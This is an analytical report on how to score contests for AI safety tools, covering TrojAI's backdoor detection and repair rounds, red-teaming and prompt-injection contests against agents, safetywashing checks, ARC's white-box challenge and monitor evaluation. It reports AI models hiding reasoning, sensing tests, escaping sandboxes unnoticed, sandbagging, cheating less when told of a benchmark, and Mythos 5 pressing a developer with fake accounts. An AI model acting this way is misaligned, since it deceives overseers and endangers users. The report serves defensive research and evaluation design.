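NIST published one part of each set of models so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept a test part, and usually a holdout part, on its own machines. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it offline on the test models. If NIST had released the test models, researchers could have studied them by hand, and a high score might have reflected their skill more than the tool's quality.

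A team could submit again about every 12 hours, so it might have learned about the test models from its scores. NIST used the holdout models to check for this. In the image round of February 2021, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, because teams had fitted their tools to the published models. But the detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had not worked out the test models from their scores.

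The first scoring formula caused more trouble. For each model, a detector received

−ln(probability it gave to the right answer)

and the lowest average won. A detector that was 99.9% sure a clean model had a trojan received 6.9 for that model, while one that was 90% sure received 2.3, although both had made the same mistake. Teams therefore spent a lot of effort adjusting their detectors' confidence. One team got the best score of a round with a detector that returned only two values, 0 and 0.92, although another of its entries was better at telling poisoned models from clean ones.

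IARPA later changed the main measure to how often a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, as it does for text detectors.

### Accuracy by type of model

The table gives the highest scores on this measure in the final report's summaries of its two main detection methods, for a selection of rounds:

| Round | What the models did | Models for practice | Models in the test | Highest score listed |
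|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 1,007 | 288 | 93% |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 95% |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 120 | 360 | 92% |
| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 144 | 144 | 96% |
| July 2023 | Moved through a simple game | 238 | 238 | 100% |
| February 2024 | Spotted malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 72% |
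| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 12 | 12 | 100% |

The scores don't rise steadily, but the tools may still have improved. The organisers tried to make the rounds harder and deliberately supplied fewer practice models over time.

NIST measured progress better by testing the detectors from each of three successive image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did better on the other rounds' models with each new round. Another team did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. All the teams had to do significant extra work to move from images to text, so an agency that had bought an image detector in 2021 would have needed a different tool for chatbots.

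Teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast and needs no inputs, but it becomes less reliable as models grow, because a small change is easier to hide in a larger model. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger, an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing and can fail when the trigger is complex, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models.

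The perfect scores for language models, apparently the program's greatest success, rest on only 12 test models. If six of the 12 had trojans, a detector that misses one trojan in ten would still catch all six 53% of the time. Some further support for the scores comes from BAIT, a tool from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, which also scored 100% on a revised version of the round at its first attempt and without tuning.

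Still, the organisers had admitted only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 poisoned models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This is a serious gap, since an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the median score by less than five percentage points, so the problem doesn't affect every type of detector equally.

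### From the contest to a real buyer

A real buyer would probably see far fewer trojans than the contest teams did. If a download site had 1,000 models and one contained a trojan, a detector that catches 95% of trojans but wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag about 50 clean models and, most likely, the one with the trojan. About 2% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 95% in a contest where half of the models are poisoned.

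Reese and colleagues call false alarms a persistent problem. Some came from clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as predicting grass wherever there is a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so some of the false alarms revealed real weaknesses, a useful by-product of the program.

Many detectors also need other models for comparison. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier detectors for language models and finds that none had been shown to recover the actual trigger, and that most rely on known clean models, and sometimes known poisoned ones, for their settings. A hospital that has downloaded a single model may have nothing to compare it with. In some later rounds, TrojAI's organisers tried to prepare teams for this by supplying only one clean and one poisoned model for practice.

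### Removing a trigger

A buyer who finds a trojan in an expensive model would usually prefer to repair it. In 2024 TrojAI added rounds for repair tools and scored them on what it called fidelity:

(share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before a tool repairs the model and 30% afterwards, while the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 80% to 72%. The tool has removed two-thirds of the trigger's success and kept nine-tenths of the accuracy, so its fidelity, the product of the two, is 0.6.

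On image models, a tool from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94, against 0.52 for a simple method that deletes some of the model's weights. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry scored 0.52, and NIST's own example program scored 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the tools worked, because the organisers included clean models, on which a tool got full marks for the first factor without removing anything.

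After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to about 41% but damaged the models so badly that they scored 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove trojans completely, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checking where models and data come from and monitoring models in use. Despite the perfect detection scores, they call language models a "security crisis". The contest's triggers for language models were fixed phrases, but newer attacks can use an abstract topic or the context of a conversation, which leaves far too many possible triggers to search.

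### What others took from TrojAI

Public evidence suggests that TrojAI's test models have been more useful to others than its detectors. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association, that the data had become a standard for much of the research on poisoned models. Reese cited Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the program but used the data to develop a kind of firewall for models that learn by trial and error. Reese is not a neutral judge of the program's influence, but this is a concrete example of an outsider using its data to build a defence.

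The final report's discussion of commercial and governmental impact mostly covers the threat and what organisations should do, and it names no company or agency that screens its models with a TrojAI detector. The program has therefore probably sped up protection only a little so far. It is also unlikely to have hastened the danger much, since a trojan detector doesn't make a model more capable. Attackers can use a published detector to refine a poisoned model, but they would still have to plant the trojan themselves.

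The program was also slow to cover the models that matter most today. Its organisers could not start on large language models until February 2023, when Meta released one that researchers could download. They held the first round on such models in April 2024, nearly a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The program did not cover reasoning models or AI agents.

Planted triggers make it easier to judge interpretability tools, because the organisers know the right answer. TrojAI's evaluators entered a tool in a 2024 academic contest that used planted triggers. The tool produced pictures of the triggers it had found in an image model, and 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was a patch of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. Such a contest can measure whether a tool explains planted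 faults, although the tool may do less well on faults that arise naturally.

### Public attacks at DEF CON and in Singapore

In red-teaming contests, participants look for faults that nobody planted. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, visitors tried to get language models to break their rules. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists three private organisers, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, and eight developers that supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The White House backed the event but did not run it. According to Michigan Public (2023), President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, came to win support for the administration's plans for AI guardrails.

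OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) explains that participants worked through set challenges on misinformation, privacy and harm to society. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation. These figures measure participation, not how easily the models failed, because they count successful and unsuccessful attempts alike.

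KQED reported that the companies promised to use the data to make their systems safer and to publish some of it. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the companies used the data for safety, because a developer can retrain a model without saying which failures prompted the change. The event gave officials and the public a vivid list of failures and may have led to repairs, but the participation figures don't show that it did.

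The organisers of the 2024 follow-up made it more like a real evaluation. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, participants examined a single model using free test software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. They practised reporting flaws properly instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several models. A well-documented report is more useful to a developer, but someone still has to act on it.

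Singapore's Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs, which ran from July 2024 to April 2025, asked for defences as well as attacks. The announcement from the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), offers winners up to $40,000. In the attack track, teams wrote programs to generate test prompts. SICW's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1)* (2024) reports that 32 of 111 teams beat the baseline, a reference result set by the organisers. The number of entries alone would therefore have greatly overstated what the track achieved.

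Jia, Zhen and colleagues (2024) write in *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* that the whole challenge aims to improve defences against automated attacks. The defence track opened after the attack track had finished. AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs* requires universal methods that protect three different language models, which is sensible because developers are more likely to adopt a method that isn't tied to one model. But the prizes were for winning submissions, so a team could be paid for a defence that no developer ever used.

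In a later and narrower contest, held in Singapore in 2026, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for leaks of private data in English and regional languages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that security was inconsistent and protection inadequate across languages. A developer can act on this finding more easily than on a general count of failures, for example by testing its safeguards in the languages where they are weakest.

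### A month of attacks on AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute sponsored a much larger contest in March and April 2025, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI security, ran it on its online platform. Entrants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated settings. In one, they tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and some of the models were not yet public. Software judged the attempts first, and government experts could decide appeals.

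Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and paid out $171,800. That is less than $3 in prize money for each success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and the institute, puts the number of participants at almost 2,000 and gives success rates per user session, which can include many attempts:

| What the agent did wrong | Entrant wrote to the agent directly | Entrant hid instructions in material the agent read | All sessions |
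|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopted a goal that broke its rules | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, but this is not very reassuring, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

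1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 3.4%, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a hopeless approach fails every time and a skilled attacker learns from failure. But every model in the contest eventually broke its rules in every type of test.

The organisers then built a test from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per setting, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of settings, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per setting, most models failed in nearly all settings. These rates are high partly because the organisers had picked attacks already known to work.

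More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more resistant. On this evidence, a government can't count on general progress in AI to fix the problem, which strengthens the case for paying for defences separately.

The results could also help attackers. Attacks that broke the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, so publishing them would endanger the customers of developers that were slow to respond. The organisers planned to release the test cases, but also to keep a private leaderboard and update it through later contests. New attacks make it harder for a developer to get a good score just by blocking the old ones.

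### The red-teaming contest in late 2026

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, has given the clearest public account of what developers changed. He recalls in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that some Chinese open models failed within minutes in the company's first contest, in September 2024. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled entrants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says the leading companies have since made their models substantially more robust.

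This suggests that the developers repaired much of what attackers found, but Fredrikson has a commercial interest in saying so because Gray Swan works for the same companies. The companies also had good reasons to improve their models without a contest, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that leaks customer records. The UK-backed contest gave its sponsors many examples to learn from, but it is unclear how much sooner the repairs came as a result.

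Gray Swan relaunched its platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, in which entrants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new settings each week until 2 November. Because developers pay this much for attacks on their own models, another government prize for the same work would probably add little. A government could do more by testing models from developers that don't sponsor such contests and by publishing results that buyers can compare.

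Comparing results over time is also getting harder. The best entrant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do it. If a future contest finds fewer failures, the models may be safer, or the entrants may be less able to break them. To help tell which explanation is right, an organiser could pay one team to attack an old model and a new one under the same settings and time limit.

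## How to score safety tools without rewarding general ability

Suppose a government offers a prize for the chatbot that gives the fewest false answers to medical questions. A team could win by finding a way to make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong, or by entering a larger model that can answer more of them correctly. But the larger model is a gain in capability, and AI companies already have strong reasons to build one.

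*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of passing off capability gains as progress in safety. The paper also introduces a check that an organiser can run on a safety test before offering money for a high score.

### Comparing two rankings

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined the 12 results into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that this score captured as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by a safety test, and measured how well the two orders agreed:

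1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% for identical rankings, about zero for unrelated ones and −100% for reversed ones.

The capability tests agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar figure measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

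| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
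| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to break its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked capability, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions in which the text doesn't reveal the answer, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on that set had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. In the second set the text contains the answer, and the correlation was 76.8% because the questions mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the second set as a measure of safety.

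A high correlation between a safety score and general ability suggests that companies will improve the property anyway as their models grow, so a prize would do little to speed that up, even if the property is important. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a test is good, because grading by coin toss would usually produce one too. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 40% or below -40% about 4% of the time by chance.

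Organisers would also need to repeat the check as models change. Ren and colleagues think some older trick-question tests once measured something separate from capability, but now mostly measure capability.

Later evidence on resistance to attack is similar. In the UK-backed contest of 2025, the more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Monitorability, like sycophancy, may get worse as models become more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

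### Five models and one subtraction

The next table applies the check to five invented models. The capability score is centred on zero, and the two safety tests run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Predicted from capability | Difference | Attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 74 | 70 | +4 | 55 |
| B | 1 | 56 | 60 | −4 | 61 |
| C | 0 | 44 | 50 | −6 | 47 |
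| D | −1 | 48 | 40 | +8 | 58 |
| E | −2 | 28 | 30 | −2 | 50 |

On the truthfulness test, only C and D swap places from the capability ranking. The sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%, so a prize for the top score would go to the most capable model. On the attack test, the order is B, D, A, E, C. The sum of *d*² is 14 and the correlation is 30%, so this test would pass the check.

An organiser who still wants to reward truthfulness can subtract the score that capability predicts from each model's actual score. The straight line that best fits the five truthfulness scores is 50 + 10 × capability, which gives the predictions in the table. Model D then ranks first because it scores 8 points above its prediction, even though its raw score is 26 points below A's. Its makers have probably done something to improve truthfulness that A's makers have not.

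I would be wary of awarding prize money by subtraction, which is better suited to a published comparison. A's makers could deliberately make it fail capability questions. If that lowered its capability score from 2 to 1 and the organiser kept the same line, A's difference would rise from 4 to 14 and it would win. The line also depends on which models the organiser included, and it is least reliable for a model more capable than all of them, which is the model a government would most want to assess.

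### Giving every entrant the same model

The more reliable remedy is to give all entrants the same model and let them change only the safety tool, so nobody can score higher by bringing a better model. In TrojAI, for example, every detector examined the same set of models.

Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would last. Researchers who studied how well image models cope with blurred or noisy pictures once used measures that controlled for general ability, and later papers moved away from them. Using those measures was a custom that researchers could ignore, but a contest organiser runs the entries and can reject any that break the rule.

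Enforcement is harder if the fixed model is a commercial one that its developer hosts and could change during the challenge. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. An organiser can avoid the problem by using a model with public weights. Either way, the organiser should use several models, some of them hidden, because a tool tuned to one may fail on another.

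The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, applied the rule very strictly in a 2026 contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) write that they would eventually like to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on huge numbers of inputs may not reveal this, because it may recognise which inputs are traps. They therefore want "white-box" methods, which work out a model's behaviour from its internals.

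The contest task is a much simpler version of that question. The organisers generate a small network with random weights. In the opening round, it had 8 hidden layers of 256 artificial neurons each. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Given only the weights, an entry must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the network's inputs are drawn at random from a standard bell curve.

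Feeding in the average input doesn't work. The average input is zero, which makes every neuron output zero. But a neuron whose total is equally likely to be positive or negative outputs something positive half the time, so its true average is above zero. In the first layer a simple formula gives the exact average:

(length of the neuron's list of weights) / √(2π)

In later layers the incoming numbers no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another, so an entry has to approximate.

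The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. To make the comparison fair, the organisers limit arithmetic instead of time, so a faster computer gives no advantage. The opening round allowed 6.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per network. Running one input through the network takes about a million, so an entry could afford roughly 65,000 samples. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives the score for each network, where lower is better, as

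(mean squared error) × max(0.1, operations used / operations allowed)

Suppose the true averages of three neurons are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.51, and an entry estimates 0.40, 0.35 and 0.55. The squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0016, and their mean is about 0.00097. If the entry used 30% of its allowance, its score is 30% of that mean, or about 0.00029. An entry that exceeds the limit has all its estimates replaced with zeros and gets no discount.

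Under this formula, doubling the number of samples halves the expected squared error but doubles the charge, so plain sampling has the same expected score whether it uses 10% of the allowance or all of it. An entry can therefore beat plain sampling only by using a better method.

The organisers also published baselines. Answering zero for every neuron gives a mean squared error of about 0.83. Tracking each neuron's average and spread from layer to layer cuts the error to 0.00075. Also tracking how neurons vary together cuts it to 0.000037, using less than 1% of the allowance. According to AIcrowd, the organisers run one chosen entry per team on networks that nobody has seen to decide the final ranking.

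Even so, the contest did not at first favour the methods its sponsor wanted. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks with 32 layers and an allowance four times larger for the next round, in which variations on sampling tended to do best. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make white-box methods more competitive. They also banned all arithmetic outside their counting software. They set aside $20,000 of that round's $100,000 in prizes for the idea that most advances ARC's research, whether or not it has the best score.

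The fixed-model rule covers only the models that entrants examine. ARC encourages them to use language models to write their entries, so a team with a stronger coding model may still have an advantage. A more serious limit is that random networks have no practical use. ARC hopes to extend the methods to trained networks by following the changes that each step of training makes, but Hilton and colleagues admit that even tiny trained networks are difficult. A winning entry would therefore need several more steps before it could protect anyone.

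### Predicting answers and proving properties

Stanford University's AIMS lab ran a contest closer to systems in use, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, from September to November 2026. Entrants wrote code to predict whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly, without running the system. The organisers already had the answers on record. A hospital could use such a predictor to send a doctor the questions its AI is likely to get wrong.

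The contest uses the Brier score, which for each prediction is

(predicted probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability that the system is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

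Stanford rightly scores each AI system separately, since what counts as a good score depends on how often the system is right. If a system is right 90% of the time, an entrant who always says 90% scores 0.09 (lower is better) without knowing anything about the questions. A score of 0.10 would be worse than always saying 90% for this system, though it would be excellent for a system that is right half the time.

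Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely tracks general ability when researchers use it to compare models' confidence in their own answers. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate model wins even though both are equally well calibrated. A measure of only the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy gives both a perfect score of zero, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%.

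Stanford's contest avoids most of this problem, because entrants can't make the recorded systems more accurate. But they may pay for their code to call models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, so a team could do better by paying for a stronger model. To reward only the method, the organisers would also have to make every team's predictor use the same model.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held yearly since 2020, comes closest to a contest in proof. Its organisers give every tool the same networks and properties to check, with a time limit. A property might be that no small change to the pixels of a road-sign photograph can change the network's answer. The tool must either prove this or produce an altered photograph that does change the answer. A wrong result loses many times more points than a right one earns, which discourages guessing. In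 the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a patch with a 2% chance of working was worth submitting. The competition's networks are far smaller than those behind chatbots, though, and nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "never deceives the user" in a form that a tool could prove.

No government runs any of these three contests. An agency could adopt their rules cheaply, since ARC's prizes totaled about $150,000, compared with $29.5 million for the AI Cyber Challenge.

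### Scoring a monitor when harm is rare

A monitor can raise a false alarm about harmless behaviour or miss a harmful case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare harmful cases can be among the transcripts searched. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a batch containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude examined those in a second scan, and the total remained four.

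A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about nearly all of the 481 million transcripts. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless score. Measures that average over every possible setting can mislead too. Suppose a company's AI agents complete a million tasks a day, one of them harmful, and its staff can check 100 alarms:

| | Broad monitor | Narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the harmful task | 95% | 80% |
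| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 100 |
| TrojAI's main measure | 97% | 90% |
| Chance that staff see the harmful task | about 1% | about 79% |

The broad monitor wins on TrojAI's measure, which only compares pairs of cases. But it raises 10,000 false alarms along with its one correct alarm, and staff have time to check only 1% of them all. A contest should instead fix the number of false alarms at a level a real team could handle, then score the share of harmful cases caught at that level. NIST did much the same when it fixed the rate of false matches in face recognition.

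Measuring that share takes many harmful cases. A monitor that misses a third of all harms still has about a 20% chance of catching all four in a test with four harmful cases. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1%, an organiser would need about 300 harmful cases without a miss. At the rate in Anthropic's search, one incident per 120 million transcripts, finding 300 would take about 36 billion transcripts. A narrower search would need fewer, because Anthropic's included many transcripts in which such a break-in was impossible, but no contest could wait for 300 real incidents.

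Organisers therefore have to collect or stage the harmful cases. AISI checked how often a monitor for cheating in tests missed examples that people had identified by hand, and described its results as a lower bound on the amount of cheating. Examples that people spotted are probably easier to detect than the ones they overlooked, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than this check suggests. In December 2025, AISI also published an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. As in TrojAI, the organisers of such a game plant what the methods have to find.

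### When the model suspects a test

Staged cases have another weakness, which is that the model may notice the staging. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, the institute describes the usual practice of having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. Its findings suggest that both kinds of evidence are getting weaker. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures:

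- Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test before its release.
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The hardest would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way.

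AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards AISI had switched off for the test, refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful for behaviour that is hard to hide.

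If a contest let entrants choose the model to be monitored, they could therefore improve their scores by picking a weak model that is easy to watch. The fixed-model rule prevents this too.

Test awareness can inflate a safety tool's score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it tentative. But if the effect is real, an entrant could submit a "safety tool" that only added that sentence to the prompt, and it would appear to prevent about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating.

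It is unclear how much test awareness changes behaviour in general. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

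During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because they were better trained or because they could tell they were being tested.

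In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A contest should therefore count a failure in a test heavily against an entry and give much less weight to a clean record.

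Organisers can reduce the problem by running each tool with and without an open hint that the task is a test, and distrusting any tool whose benefit depends on the hint. They can test monitors on recordings of agents at work, with some harmful episodes mixed in. A recorded model can't react to the monitor, so every entrant faces the same behaviour. But recordings don't show how a model would adapt once it knew about the monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

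### Interpretability without an answer key

Ren and colleagues left transparency research, which includes interpretability, out of their study because it had no well-established tests to correlate. Contests have since covered parts of it where the organisers have an answer to mark entries against. Entrants can build detectors for planted triggers or, in ARC's contest, estimate averages in random networks.

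There is still no agreed way to score an explanation of something a model learned by itself. If a tool reports that a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's postcode, the postcode may be only one of several causes. The explanation may also hold for the examples the tool examined but fail on others. There is also no accepted way to measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. Anthropic's figure of 43% is hard to verify for similar reasons. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's suspicion that it was being tested had influenced it, but no one has a list of the true influences to compare the ratings with.

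An agency could still pay for predictions. It could ask entrants which rejected applications the model would accept if only the postcode changed, then run the model to check their answers. A good language model might guess many of these from the applications alone, so the organisers should run the same predictor with and without access to the model's internals. If it is right 85% of the time with access and 80% without, interpretability has added five percentage points, and the prize should depend on that gain.

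## Cryptography competitions: approval only after public attack

Cryptographers also lack a direct score for the property they care about most. They want ciphers that nobody can break, but for almost every cipher in practical use, nobody knows how to prove that no fast attack exists. NIST therefore relies on public attack. Designers publish their entries, rivals and outsiders spend years trying to break them, and NIST turns one or more of the survivors into a federal standard. Speed matters mostly for choosing between entries that already look secure.

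IBM designed the previous encryption standard, DES, in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. IBM and the NSA kept some of the reasoning behind the design secret, so outsiders suspected a back door for years. On 12 September 1997, NIST called for designs for a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and required the algorithm to be public.

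### The procedure

NIST consults on its requirements, then publishes them with a deadline. An AES entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and its designers had to waive royalties if it won. The key length gives attackers an exact target. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so any method that finds the key with clearly less work than trying them all counts as a break, even if it is impractical to run.

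NIST then publishes every complete entry for anyone to attack. In its current contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it, NIST posts all relevant comments in full, according to its *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. After each round, it drops some entries and explains why in writing. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) gives the reasons for cutting the AES candidates from 15 to five.

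| Contest | Formal call | Complete entries | Left after each cut | Choice | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | September 1997 | 15 | 5 | Rijndael, October 2000 | November 2001 |
| SHA-3 | November 2007 | 51 | 14, then 5 | Keccak, October 2012 | August 2015 |
| Post-quantum | December 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | Four designs in July 2022, a fifth in March 2025 | First three in August 2024 |
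| Additional signatures | September 2022 | 40 | 14, then 9 | None yet | None yet |

SHA-3 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint that reveals later changes. The post-quantum contest was for encryption and digital signature methods that would withstand attacks by quantum computers.

NIST considered all five AES finalists secure enough and chose Rijndael for its overall balance of security, speed and ease of use. In the SHA-3 contest, it valued Keccak for working differently from the existing standard, which made a single attack unlikely to break both. In 2013 NIST proposed changing Keccak's security settings to make it faster. Cryptographers objected that these were not the settings they had reviewed, and NIST restored the original ones.

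### The break of SIKE

SIKE was a post-quantum entry for agreeing on a secret key over an open network. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind it in 2011, and a team that included Microsoft and Amazon researchers entered it in 2017. Its public keys were much smaller than those of its rivals.

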